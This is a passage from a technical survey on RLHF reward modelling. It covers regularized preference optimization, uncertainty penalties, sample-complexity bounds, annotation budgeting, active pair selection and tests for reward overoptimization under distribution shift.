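Here y comes from the policy, y₀ comes from a baseline policy, L(r) is the usual loss on the comparisons, and ω sets the adversary's strength. The adversary chooses r to lower the policy's reward relative to the baseline, but a reward function that contradicts the labels raises L(r). The adversary can therefore lower the policy's relative reward substantially only where the comparisons leave the reward uncertain.

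This looks impractical, but it reduces to a familiar loss. If the class of reward functions is convex, for example, the order of maximizing and minimizing doesn't matter, so one can first find the best policy for a fixed r. That policy's regularized value is τ log Z(x), the term that nobody can compute. The baseline response's reward contains the same term, so it cancels, as in direct preference optimization, and what remains to minimize is

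the direct preference optimization loss − ωτ · E[log π(y₀ | x)].

The second term is the ordinary supervised loss for imitating the baseline. Liu, Lu and colleagues use the responses annotators chose in the dataset as that baseline, so their method, regularized preference optimization, amounts to direct preference optimization plus imitation of those responses.

Their example has one prompt, compared once, with responses a, b and c whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the label prefers a to b. Direct preference optimization drives the probability of b to zero but doesn't determine how to split the probability between a and c. One solution gives each of them 0.5, for an average reward of 0.5, which is worse than the reference policy's 0.675. With the imitation term, the policy always responds with a.

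It would also always give b if the annotator had picked b, which happens with probability 1 − σ(0.5), or 38%. Averaged over both labels, the method's expected reward is 0.81, still better than the reference. Imitation keeps the policy from drifting to responses nobody compared, but it doesn't correct a wrong label. In a real model, only the weights shared with other prompts can correct it.

In the accompanying theorem, the bound on the loss relative to any covered policy falls as 1/√n. It grows with the square of the coverage coefficient, whereas Zhu and colleagues' bound grows linearly. The square appears because ω is set without knowing the coefficient; a developer who knew it could choose ω to get a linear bound. For a linear reward with 4,096 weights, rewards between 0 and 1, a coefficient of 1 and 40,000 comparisons, the bound is about 20, although the loss cannot exceed 1. In experiments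 on two 7-billion-parameter chat models, however, Liu and colleagues report better results than direct preference optimization on held-out prompts and on two standard chat benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0.

### Penalties for estimated uncertainty

Other methods estimate how uncertain each reward is and subtract a penalty. The most common approach trains several reward models and uses their disagreement to estimate the uncertainty. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes combining the models by taking the lowest reward or by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. It notes that taking the lowest reward can be so conservative that performance suffers.

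Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive both rules from one formula. They treat the reward of a response as a random quantity r and let an adversary change its distribution at a cost of τ per unit of KL divergence. The worst-case reward is then

−τ · log E[e^(−r/τ)].

As τ grows, this approaches the mean, and as τ shrinks, it approaches the lowest value in the ensemble. If r has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance V, it equals μ − V/(2τ). The KL penalty then sets the weight on the variance, so the developer doesn't have to tune it.

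Hahami and colleagues recommend μ − V/(2τ) as the default for small ensembles, since a few models are too few to estimate the shape of the distribution. But this formula can give very bad results when τ is small. In their illustration, eight of ten reward models rate a suspicious response highly and two flag it. If the eight give it a reward of 2 and the two give it −1, the mean is 1.4 and the results are as follows:

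| τ | Exact formula | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −6.6 |
| 0.04 | −0.94 | −18.6 |

At τ = 0.04 the approximation is far below the lowest reward that any model gave. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge this problem and allow the adversary's cost to differ from the KL weight, which brings back a setting to tune.

Comparison data also create a difficulty for ensembles because each reward model can add its own constant to the scores for a prompt. Suppose model A gives two responses 12 and 5, and model B gives them 1 and 1.5. Taking the lower score for each response always selects B's, so A has no influence and the second response wins. If a reference response to the same prompt scores 6 under A and 0 under B, subtracting these scores leaves 6 and −1 for A, and 1 and 1.5 for B. The lower scores are now 1 and −1, so the first response wins. The subtraction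 serves the same purpose as Zhu and colleagues' vector v.

An alternative uses the embedding φ in the reward model's last layer. If that layer is linear, √(φᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹φ) measures how unusual a response is, and it equals the coverage coefficient for a single response with v = 0. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) uses this approach because it needs less computation than an ensemble. Bayesian versions treat the last layer's weights as random and give each reward a normal distribution, so the formula μ − V/(2τ) is exact. They require one pass through the network and a multiplication by a d × d matrix.

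There is some evidence that uncertainty penalties help. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) trained a reward ensemble of small add-on (LoRA) modules and optimized a summarization policy against it. Optimizing the mean reward still led to significant overoptimization, even though the modules were deliberately diverse. Subtracting an uncertainty penalty eliminated the overoptimization, as judged by a separate "gold" reward model. The penalty also lowered the learned reward, possibly because it kept the policy away from unfamiliar responses, whether good or bad.

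Later methods move the penalty to different stages of training:

- *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) builds it into the preference loss. An uncertain chosen response gets a smaller increase in probability, and an uncertain rejected response gets a larger decrease.
- *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) predicts a distribution for each reward and compares it with those of the policy's recent responses. Since that comparison set moves with the policy, a gradual drift might not register as unusual.
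- *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model itself to be pessimistic. Policies trained on it did better without a KL penalty than with one.

All these methods depend on a good estimate of uncertainty, which is hard to check with single-comparison data. Ensembles can greatly underestimate their error, as in the image experiments described earlier. Reward models that start from the same language model and train on the same 40,000 pairs may also agree on a feature simply because those pairs contain no evidence against it.

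### When the KL penalty is enough

A KL penalty may make a pessimistic reward unnecessary, as well as the other way round. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that a developer can optimize the fitted reward without pessimism if the objective includes a KL penalty and the data cover the reference policy. "Greedy" here means using the fitted reward as it is, and the policy still samples responses with probabilities proportional to π_ref · exp(r̂/τ).

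Their theorem for the Bradley-Terry model assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the true reward is one of N candidate functions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's regularized objective is within ε of the best possible value if

n ≥ (6/τ) · e^(2/τ + 1) · C_ref · log(N/δ) / ε.

The coverage coefficient C_ref is the largest value of

π_ref(y | x) π_ref(y′ | x) / (μ₁(y | x) μ₂(y′ | x))

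over all prompts and pairs of responses, where μ₁ and μ₂ are the distributions of the first and second responses in the data. If the developer samples both responses from the reference policy, C_ref is 1.

The number of comparisons grows as 1/ε, compared with order dΛ²/(γ²ε²) in Theorem 3.2. The faster rate comes from the curvature of the KL penalty. Suppose response A is truly better than B by 0.1, but the fitted reward is 0.1 higher for B. Without a KL penalty, the policy picks B and loses 0.1. With τ = 1 and a reference policy that gives each response 50%, the policy picks A with probability 47.5% instead of the optimal 52.5%, and the regularized objective falls by only 0.005. Near the optimum, the loss is proportional to the squared reward error, which shrinks as 1/n.

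Pessimism is unnecessary for a different reason. The previous section's limit on density ratios, here e^(1/τ), holds for the best policy under any reward function with values between 0 and 1. Data that cover the reference policy therefore cover every policy the algorithm could choose. For pairs, the coverage coefficient is at most e^(2/τ) times as large. Combined with bounded rewards and the KL penalty, the assumption that Wu and colleagues call single-policy coverage therefore amounts to coverage of all the candidate policies.

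The four-response example shows why the data must cover the reference policy. Suppose τ = 1 and the reference policy gives each response 25%. If the single label on code is wrong, the greedy policy still puts 80% of its probability on code, compared with 27% under the best policy, and its regularized objective is 0.60 below the optimum. More comparisons of the same kind would not help. The data never include plain text with a worked example, so C_ref is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply.

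Read literally, the definition would also rule out all single-comparison data, because Wu and colleagues define μ₁ and μ₂ as the empirical distributions of responses in the dataset. If a prompt occurs once, each distribution gives probability 1 to a single response, so C_ref is infinite for any reference policy that can give another response. But the proof requires only the distributions from which the responses were sampled, and under those C_ref can be 1. The proof also doesn't require repeated prompts, as long as one class of reward functions covers all the prompts. If every prompt had its own unrelated scores, log N would grow with the number of prompts, and the bound would not improve as prompts were added.

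The factor (6/τ)e^(2/τ + 1) is 121 at τ = 1, 1.8 million at τ = 0.2, and about 2 × 10^24 at τ = 0.04. Keeping the number of comparisons reasonable therefore requires a large τ, which limits how far the policy can move and how much it can gain. Suppose the reference policy gives the best response to each prompt a probability of 1%. Always choosing that response gives a KL divergence of log 100 ≈ 4.6, so ensuring that the regularized optimum is within 0.1 of the best average reward takes a τ of about 0.1/4.6 ≈ 0.022. The exponential term alone is then about 10^40.

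Wu and colleagues' simulations don't test this regime. They use six possible responses, five-dimensional embeddings and τ = 1, and they collect comparisons during training instead of using a fixed dataset. In these simulations, the greedy policy did almost as well as methods that deliberately explore uncertain responses.

### Pessimism together with a KL penalty

Pessimism can remove the exponential factor without giving up the faster rate. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, analyze a learner that observes noisy rewards for S prompts with A possible responses each. It subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√m from the average reward of a response observed m times, then applies the usual KL formula. Apart from logarithms, its loss is on the order of

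- SAC*/(τn) if 1/τ is below about √(n/(SAC*)), and
- √(SAC*/n) if the KL penalty is weaker.

Here C* is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the optimal regularized policy to its probability under the reference policy. Ji and colleagues also prove lower bounds of the same order in both cases, so no method can keep the 1/n rate when the KL penalty is weak. For example, if SAC* were 4,096, the boundary with 40,000 observations would be τ = 0.32.

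The coefficient C* can be as large as e^(1/τ), but it is often much smaller. If the reference policy gives the best responses a total probability of 10%, C* is at most 10 for every τ, while the greedy theorem still has a factor of e^51 at τ = 0.04.

| | Pessimism, no KL penalty | KL penalty, no pessimism | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Zhu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Ji and colleagues |
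| Feedback | Comparisons | Comparisons | Rewards |
| Data must cover | One good policy, in the embedding | The reference policy | The regularized optimal policy |
| Data needed for a loss of ε | dΛ²/(γ²ε²) | e^(2/τ) · C_ref · log N/(τε) | SAC*/(τε), or SAC*/ε² with a weak KL penalty |

Ji and colleagues' result isn't useful for single-comparison data, because their learner estimates each prompt separately. If every prompt occurs once, S equals n. With a weak KL penalty, the bound is then at least √2, although rewards never exceed 1. With a strong penalty, the bound is at least 2/τ, although the untrained reference policy is always within 1/(8τ) of the optimum. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) uses pessimism to obtain the 1/ε rate when prompts share a reward function, and extends its methods to comparisons. It also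 proves that dependence on a single policy's coverage is unavoidable under a KL penalty.

The newest results extend the fast rate to other settings. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) proves it for a penalty that reverses the direction of the KL divergence. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, prove it for decisions with H steps, both with and without pessimism. Without pessimism, the bound contains the factor e^(H(H+1)/τ), which for a single step equals the e^(2/τ) in the greedy theorem. Pessimism removes this factor.

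## How to spend an annotation budget on prompts, responses and labels

One comparison per prompt makes sense when labels are the main expense and the developer wants to learn what holds on average across prompts. When prompts are expensive to obtain, a few labels on each can be better. Ranking several responses to the same prompt can also be a good use of an annotator's time, because the annotator reads the prompt only once.

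### Why one label per prompt is a good default

Suppose a developer wants to know how often annotators agree with a reward model. Agreement is common on some prompts and rare on others, and τ² is the variance of this rate between prompts. A single label is also a noisy measure of the rate on its own prompt, and σ² is the variance of that noise. (Elsewhere, τ is the weight of the KL penalty and σ is the sigmoid.) With m randomly chosen prompts and k independent labels on each, the variance of the estimated average is

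(τ² + σ²/k) / m.

Adding prompts reduces both terms of the variance, while adding labels to the same prompts reduces only the second. With a fixed total of n = mk labels, the variance is (kτ² + σ²)/n, which is smallest at k = 1. The same effect occurs in cluster sampling. Surveying four people in each of 100 households is usually less informative than surveying one person in each of 400, because people in the same household resemble each other.

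The ten participants mentioned earlier agreed with themselves 68% of the time, which gives a rough average σ² of (1 − 0.68)/2 = 0.16. If a reward model agrees with 70% of labels, the total variance of one label is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which leaves 0.05 for τ². With these values, 40,000 labels spread over 10,000 prompts would be only as precise as about 23,000 labels each on a separate prompt.

If a new prompt costs c_p and a label costs c_l, a budget of B pays for m = B/(c_p + kc_l) prompts. The variance is then

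(τ² + σ²/k)(c_p + kc_l) / B,

and setting its derivative with respect to k to zero gives

k = √( c_pσ² / (c_lτ²) ).

If a prompt costs four times as much as a label and σ² = 4τ², the best number of labels per prompt is k = 4. Using one label per prompt would raise the variance by 56%, but using two or eight would raise it by only 12.5%, so k does not have to be exact. With the rougher values σ² = 0.16 and τ² = 0.05, a second label is worth buying once a prompt costs more than about 0.6 times as much as a label.

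Here c_p covers writing the prompt and generating two responses. The cost of reading them is part of c_l, because every annotator has to read them. On a site such as Arena, where visitors write the prompts for free, c_p is close to zero and one label per prompt is best. If a lawyer has to write each prompt, c_p may be several times c_l.

When Liu and colleagues built Skywork-Reward-V2, each human label cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 and took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. A team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. At those rates, 40,000 labels would cost $4,000 to $28,000 and take 13 to 20 weeks.

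A similar rule applies when a developer estimates a policy's average reward by sampling responses. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* counts the computation needed to process each prompt and to generate each response, so a further response to the same prompt adds only the computation to generate it. If every response takes the same computation and processing a prompt takes none, one response per prompt is best. Otherwise, the best number follows the same square-root formula, with the variance between responses in place of σ². The paper does not derive a corresponding rule for preference labels.

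### Goals that the calculation ignores

The formula concerns an average, so it does not help a developer who needs the preference probability for one particular pair. It also leaves out the value of information that only repeated labels can provide, such as whether disagreement comes from noise or from missing knowledge. Without some repeats, a developer cannot even estimate τ² and σ² separately.

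Labeling a small share of pairs twice reduces precision only slightly. If a developer with 40,000 labels puts a second label on 2,000 pairs, the dataset covers 38,000 prompts instead of 40,000. With the values above, the standard error of the average rises by less than 2%.

Fitting a reward model also differs from estimating an average. If the reward is exactly linear in the embedding, the features account for all differences between prompts, so τ² is effectively zero. A second label on an old pair is then as useful as a label on a new pair with the same embedding difference, which matches the rate Lu and colleagues found for ranking chatbots. But new pairs also add new embedding differences. With ten labels per pair, 40,000 labels cover only 4,000 pairs, too few to determine 4,096 weights even if the labels had no noise.

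The formula assumes that the labels are unbiased and that the prompts are a random sample of the ones that matter. Adding prompts reduces variance, but it does not correct systematic errors in the labels. When Liu and colleagues added 12 million uncurated pairs to their seed data, the reward model barely improved, but its performance rose steadily when they curated the added pairs first.

### Ranking several responses

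An annotator who has already read a prompt can rank four responses to it instead of comparing two. The usual model for such rankings is Plackett-Luce, which extends Bradley-Terry. In this model, the annotator picks a response as the best with probability proportional to e^r, where r is its reward, then picks the next best from the rest in the same way until all are ranked. A developer can fit the reward model to the probability of the whole ranking, or split a ranking of K responses into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treat them as separate comparisons, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

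Zhu and colleagues analyze both methods for linear rewards. Their error bound for the split pairs (Theorem 4.2) has the same form as the bound for single comparisons, with n as the number of prompts. This bound does not improve with K, so 10,000 rankings of nine responses get the same guarantee as 10,000 single comparisons. The bound for whole rankings (Theorem 4.1) is worse, with an extra factor of K² (81 for nine responses) and a less favorable dependence on the size of the rewards.

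Fitting whole rankings is better than splitting them into pairs, although these bounds suggest the opposite. Theorem 4.3 gives the exact variances of both methods for large n, and by a standard result in statistics, fitting whole rankings has the smaller variance. Zhu and colleagues attribute the factor of K² to a loose proof. In their simulations with three reward weights and 10 to 500 rankings, fitting whole rankings also gave smaller errors, and the gap was larger for nine responses than for four.

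For responses with nearly equal rewards, one can calculate how many separate comparisons a ranking is worth. Assume that the linear model is correct and that the responses' embeddings are independent draws with the same spread on every prompt. The Fisher information, which is the inverse of the large-sample variance, then gives these values:

| Responses ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Worth in separate comparisons, whole ranking | Worth if split into pairs |
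|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

Ranking nine responses to one prompt produces 36 pairs, which together provide about as much information as 11 or 12 comparisons on separate prompts, because an unusually good or bad impression of one response affects all eight pairs that include it.

Whether rankings save money depends on whether annotators spend more time reading or deciding. If they spend most of it reading, rankings are better, because eight responses can make two rankings of four, worth 7.7 comparisons, or four separate pairs, worth 4. If they spend most of it deciding, separate pairs are better, because sorting four responses two at a time can take five decisions and yields a ranking worth 3.8 comparisons, while five separate pairs are worth 5. People also find long rankings hard, and Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation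 to ask for preferences over no more than seven options.

#### Experiments with fewer prompts and longer rankings

Song, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this choice directly in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*. They took prompts from HH-RLHF, each with two responses, added two more responses from other language models, and ranked all four with a reward model. Each dataset in the table contains 48,000 ranked responses. They fine-tuned two language models on these datasets, either with a loss based on the whole ranking or by imitating only the top response. A second reward model then scored the results.

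| Model and training | 24,000 prompts, 2 responses | 16,000 prompts, 3 responses | 12,000 prompts, 4 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, ranking loss | 53.8 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| OPT-1.3B, imitation | 52.6 | 54.2 | 55.1 |
| LLaMA-7B, ranking loss | 55.2 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| LLaMA-7B, imitation | 54.6 | 55.5 | 56.1 |

Fewer prompts with longer rankings did better in every row, and GPT-4's judgments agreed. With the ranking loss, 3,000 prompts with four responses each gave scores of 54.2 and 55.4 for the two models, slightly higher than the scores from 24,000 prompts with two responses each.

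However, this is weak evidence about reward models. Longer rankings helped imitation, which uses a ranking only to find the best response, about as much as they helped the ranking loss. The best of four responses is usually better than the best of two, so longer rankings gave the model better examples to copy, which would not help a reward model. The budget also counted responses instead of pairs, so the datasets with four responses per prompt contained three times as many pairs as those with two. Finally, a reward model did the ranking, so the rankings had none of the inconsistency of human judgments.

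A similar experiment in document search had the opposite result. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) kept the total number of positive labels fixed and compared labeling one relevant passage per query with labeling two, three or four passages for fewer queries. The quality of the top search results fell as the number of labels per query rose. The search models had to handle many different queries, whereas Song and colleagues' language models could already respond to most prompts and mainly needed to learn a general style. A reward model probably learns general preferences from a few prompts but needs many different prompts to learn when those preferences change. For test sets, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that more responses per prompt help when the reward model picks the best of several responses, but the gains shrink quickly.

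### Comparing answers to different prompts

An annotator could also compare responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues argue that these comparisons produce more accurate labels because the responses differ more in reward. Two responses from the same language model to the same prompt are often about equally good, and annotators make more mistakes when the difference is small.

In Sun and colleagues' example, the rewards of responses to one prompt are normally distributed with variance s², and annotators choose the better response with probability sigmoid(β × the reward difference), where β is again the annotator's reliability. The paper gives an average label accuracy of 67.5% when β²s² = 1 and 84.3% when β²s² = 10. These figures are too low because they were calculated with a variance of β²s² for the scaled reward difference. Both rewards vary, so the variance should be 2β²s², as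 in the paper's own derivation, which gives accuracies of 72.5% and 88.3%.

If the average reward also varies between prompts, with the same variance s², and β²s² = 1, comparing answers to different prompts raises label accuracy from 72.5% to 77.8%. Sun and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which holds whenever the rewards on every prompt follow the same symmetric, single-peaked shape, up to a shift and a change of scale, and annotators' accuracy rises with the reward difference at a decreasing rate.

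More accurate labels are not necessarily more useful. Part of the larger reward difference comes from the prompts, and that part is irrelevant when a policy chooses between responses to the same prompt. A label's information about a feature's weight is proportional to p(1 − p) times the squared difference in that feature, where p is the preference probability. In the example, the larger reward differences reduce the average of p(1 − p) by 17%. If the prompts differ only in ways that never distinguish two responses to the same prompt, such as topic, each label therefore gives about 17% less information about a typical response feature. But if responses to different prompts differ more in the features that matter within a prompt, such as politeness, the squared differences could double, and each label would then give 67% more information.

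#### Simulated annotators

In experiments by Sun and colleagues, reward models trained on comparisons between responses to different prompts generally picked better responses than models trained on the same number of comparisons within prompts. The experiments used prompts from the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF, with Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B as base models, each with and without extra fine-tuning. Public "golden" reward models provided the labels, with simulated noise. The number of annotations ranged from 5,000 to 40,000, and the main comparison between the two designs used 40,000. Each trained reward model picked the best of 500 responses to every test prompt, and the golden reward model scored its choice.

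To find out why, Sun and colleagues generated ten responses per prompt and selected pairs by their golden scores. When they paired the two middle-ranked responses, training on same-prompt comparisons often produced reward models that barely improved on the base model, and comparing responses across prompts helped a great deal. When they paired the best response with the worst, the two designs did about equally well. Randomly chosen pairs had score differences similar to those of the middle-ranked pairs, so in practice many same-prompt comparisons may be too close to be very informative.

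But the simulated annotators relied on a golden reward model, which scores answers to all prompts on a single scale. People may not have such a scale, and same-prompt comparisons cannot establish one. A second network that uses similar embeddings may easily reproduce the golden model's scale, even if that scale has little to do with what people value.

Annotators might judge the prompts instead of the responses. An annotator who prefers a good answer to a cooking question over a good answer about burglary may be reacting to the burglary. Annotators could also disagree more about whether a poem is better than a proof than about which of two proofs is better, which would cancel the gain in accuracy. They would also need to read two prompts, so each label would take longer.

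A fair test would have two groups of annotators work the same number of hours, one comparing responses to the same prompt and the other comparing responses to different prompts. It would then evaluate the reward model trained on each group's labels on new same-prompt comparisons. Comparing responses to closely related prompts, such as two requests for a cover letter, might keep some of the benefit of cross-prompt comparison while asking annotators a more natural question.

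### Choosing which pairs to label

Language models can generate far more pairs than people can label. Active learning uses the current reward model to choose the next pairs. Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing the pair whose embedding difference z the data cover least, which is the one with the largest zᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹z. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, also take into account how uncertain the outcome is. For a linear reward model, the Fisher information matrix is

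F = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) zᵢzᵢᵀ,

where the sum is over comparisons and pᵢ is the predicted preference probability. A method called D-optimal design chooses the pairs that make the determinant of F as large as possible, which makes the confidence region for the weights as small as possible.

The earlier example with four labeled prompts and two features, accuracy and length, shows the effect of the extra factor. If the fitted weights stay the same, one more label shrinks the area of the confidence region as follows:

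| Next pair to label | Difference (accuracy, length) | Predicted preference | Reduction in area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differs a little in accuracy | (1, 0) | 70% | 15% |
| The two emails | (2, −1) | 78% | 31% |
| The two emails, a second time | (2, −1) | 78% | 19% more |
| Four times the emails' difference | (8, −4) | 99.4% | 22% |

The coverage-only rule would choose the last pair because its embedding difference is the largest. D-optimal design chooses the emails because the outcome of the last comparison is almost completely predictable. Under D-optimal design, a second label on the emails also adds less than the first, which tends to spread labels over different kinds of pairs. Two of these pairs can come from the same prompt if their responses differ in different ways.

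Shen and colleagues tested eight selection methods with Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, again with golden reward models as annotators. They used 40,000 training prompts with ten responses each. In every round, they drew 500 prompts, used each method to choose between 125 and 1,000 pairs from a pool of about 20,000, and retrained the reward model. They applied the linear formula to the reward model's last-layer features. D-optimal design and a version that also counts the information in earlier labels gave the best and most stable results at ranking 500 responses to new prompts and picking the best of them. Both methods worked better with small batches because the reward model could then guide the choices more often.

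Entropy sampling, one of the simpler methods, chooses pairs with predictions near 50%, but the two responses may be nearly identical. Another simple method chooses the pairs with the largest predicted reward difference, but their outcomes are often obvious. Allowing comparisons between different prompts improved most of the results. Entropy sampling gained the most, probably because two responses to different prompts can have equal predicted rewards and still differ in many features, so the label provides new information. Its larger gain also suggests that comparisons across prompts helped in these simulations not only because they had larger reward differences.

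#### How many labels selection can save

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, measured how many labels can be saved when training reward models that judge each step of a mathematical solution. They trained several scoring heads on one network and requested labels from a larger language model only for solutions where the heads disagreed or their average prediction was not confident. With labels for half of a pool of 100,000 solutions, this method matched the accuracy of training on the fully labelled pool. At that budget, it scored 3.3 percentage points higher than random selection on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake in a solution.

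Duan and colleagues then applied the method to more than a million solutions and kept about 60% for labeling. The resulting model scored 75.0% on ProcessBench, 0.7 points above the previous best model of its size, at an estimated 20% of that model's annotation cost.

Savings may be smaller for preference data than for proof steps. A step in a proof is normally either right or wrong, so an uncertain prediction usually means the model has something to learn. With preferences, a prediction of 50% may be correct because people are evenly split. If annotators judge legal advice almost at random, a method that selects only comparisons with predictions near 50% will keep choosing legal advice without learning much. D-optimal design is less prone to this because another label adds less once the data cover that kind of difference between responses.

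The best choice also depends on how long a label takes. In the example above, the email pair reduces the logarithm of the area 2.2 times as much as the pair that differs only a little in accuracy. If the email pair takes more than 2.2 times as long to judge, the other pair is the better use of time. Judgments for Skywork-Reward-V2 took from 10 seconds to 5 minutes, so such differences could easily change which pair is better. *QUIVER* (2026) uses the same principle to choose between less and more demanding kinds of question in an optimization problem with several goals. It suggests that developers of language models could use pairwise comparisons for most of training and save more detailed questions for the end, when the remaining responses are all good, but it does not test this on language models.

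Selection also changes the mix of comparisons, which matters when the embedding omits information that affects preferences. In the earlier example of prompts that ask for detail or brevity, a selection method that kept choosing the prompts that ask for brevity could reverse the model's preference on every prompt.

To favor informative pairs without skewing the data, a developer can choose pairs at random, with higher probabilities for the more informative ones, and weight each comparison by the inverse of its probability. The weighted data then represent the original mix, as long as every pair could have been chosen. If the developer always takes the pairs scored as most informative, the rest are never chosen, and weighting cannot correct for their absence.

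## Detecting overoptimization and distribution shift without repeated prompts

The trained policy will write responses that no annotator has judged, however well the developer spends the annotation budget. Training raises the learned reward of these responses whether or not they are better. Held-out comparisons don't establish whether the new responses are better, because they contain responses from before training.

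### The highest score tends to contain a large error

Suppose a policy writes 500 equally good responses to one prompt, and the reward model's errors on them are independent and normal with standard deviation s. The largest of 500 standard normal draws averages 3.04, so the top-scored response is overrated by about 3s on average. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) give averages of 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16. They warn that the usual approximation, √(2 log K) for K candidates, holds only when K is large. Even at K = 500, it gives 3.53 instead of 3.04.

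If s = 0.5, the winner's score is about 1.5 above that of a typical response, and the reward model predicts that annotators will prefer the winner 82% of the time, but they prefer it 50% of the time. Telling these rates apart takes about 15 labels on the same pair, and single-comparison data contain no labels for that pair because the response is new. But the same inflation occurs on every prompt, so one label on each of 15 different prompts would show that the predictions are too high on average, though not on which prompts.

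Real errors are not independent across candidates, since all the scores come from the same weights. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a bound that doesn't require them to be. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the winner is overrated by at most s√(2 log K) on average. This excludes any error shared by all responses to the prompt, which doesn't affect the choice. The winner's true reward falls short of the best candidate's by at most 2s√(2 log K). This second bound was very loose in their simulations, where the shortfall never exceeded 12% of it.

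When the responses differ in quality, part of the winner's high score is real. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* works this out for true rewards with variance v and independent normal errors with variance s². The real share of the gain is v/(v + s²), and the same two variances determine the reward model's accuracy a at ranking random pairs by true reward. The paper relates the two numerically, but there is a simple formula:

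real share = sin²(π(a − ½)).

At 75% accuracy, half of the apparent gain is real. At 90% accuracy, 90% of it is.

Under these assumptions, more optimization never lowers the true reward, because the share of the reward gain that is real stays the same. The true reward can fall only for some other reason, such as errors that grow as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. When *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* used one reward model to measure true reward, the true reward barely fell as optimization continued. When it used another, the true reward fell clearly for nearly every model the policy was optimized against, although the accuracies were similar.

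### Old comparisons become uninformative

Held-out accuracy averages over the old responses, so it doesn't reflect shifts like the one in the earlier code example, where pairs with code rise from 1% of the total to half. If a reward model ranks 75% of ordinary pairs correctly but only 30% of pairs with code, its accuracy falls to 52.5% after the shift, while its held-out accuracy stays at 74.6%.

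*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case outside language modeling. A model predicts outcomes with arbitrarily small average error on historical data from randomly assigned treatments, yet the treatment with the best predicted outcome achieves nothing. Testing the model on separate data from the same source doesn't reveal the problem.

A developer could try to correct for the shift by giving more weight to old comparisons that resemble the new policy's output. Each comparison gets a weight equal to its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The cost is a loss of precision. With n comparisons, the weighted average is about as precise as an ordinary average of

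n / (1 + χ²)

comparisons, where χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the data to the new policy. The quantity 1 + χ² is the average density ratio from the section on coverage. In the code example it is 25.3, so 40,000 comparisons are worth about 1,600.

For best-of-K sampling, 1 + χ² is exactly K²/(2K − 1), or about K/2, because a response whose score is at quantile u becomes K·u^(K−1) times as likely. The table assumes 40,000 comparisons of responses drawn from the starting policy.

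| Candidates per prompt | 1 + χ² | Effective comparisons, new response against old | Effective comparisons, both responses new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3 | 17,500 | 7,700 |
| 16 | 8.3 | 4,800 | 590 |
| 64 | 32 | 1,240 | 38 |
| 500 | 250 | 160 | 0.6 |

Reinforcement learning often moves the policy further. The average density ratio is at least e^KL, so at a KL divergence of 10, 40,000 comparisons have an effective sample size of less than two.

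Developers usually estimate the effective sample size from the weights of their existing comparisons, and this estimate can be far too high. Suppose no old response contains code, and the new policy writes code half the time but is otherwise unchanged. Every old response then has the same weight, ½, so the estimate is the full 40,000, even though the data contain nothing about half of the new responses. *FERPO* (2026), a reinforcement learning paper that uses the same formula, also distinguishes this estimate from the divergence between the full distributions.

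### How many fresh comparisons a test needs

The alternative is to collect new labels. Suppose the reward model's accuracy on old responses is known to be 75%, and the developer wants to detect a fall to 70% on new ones with a two-sided 5% test and 80% power. The number of comparisons is

(1.96·√(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.84·√(0.70 × 0.30))² / 0.05² ≈ 610.

The 610 comparisons can be single labels on different prompts. At the prices Liu and colleagues reported for Skywork-Reward-V2, these labels would cost between $61 and $427. If the old accuracy also has to be estimated, the test needs about 1,250 comparisons from each period.

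A drop in accuracy is much harder to detect when it affects only a few kinds of prompt. Suppose accuracy falls from 75% to 50% on requests for legal letters, which make up 2% of prompts. Overall accuracy then falls by only half a percentage point, and detecting that takes about 59,000 random comparisons. A developer who already suspects a problem with legal letters needs only 26 comparisons on those requests.

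Testing many groups is the obvious compromise, but a 5% test on each of 100 healthy groups would produce about five false alarms. Dividing the 5% by the number of groups prevents this at the cost of larger samples:

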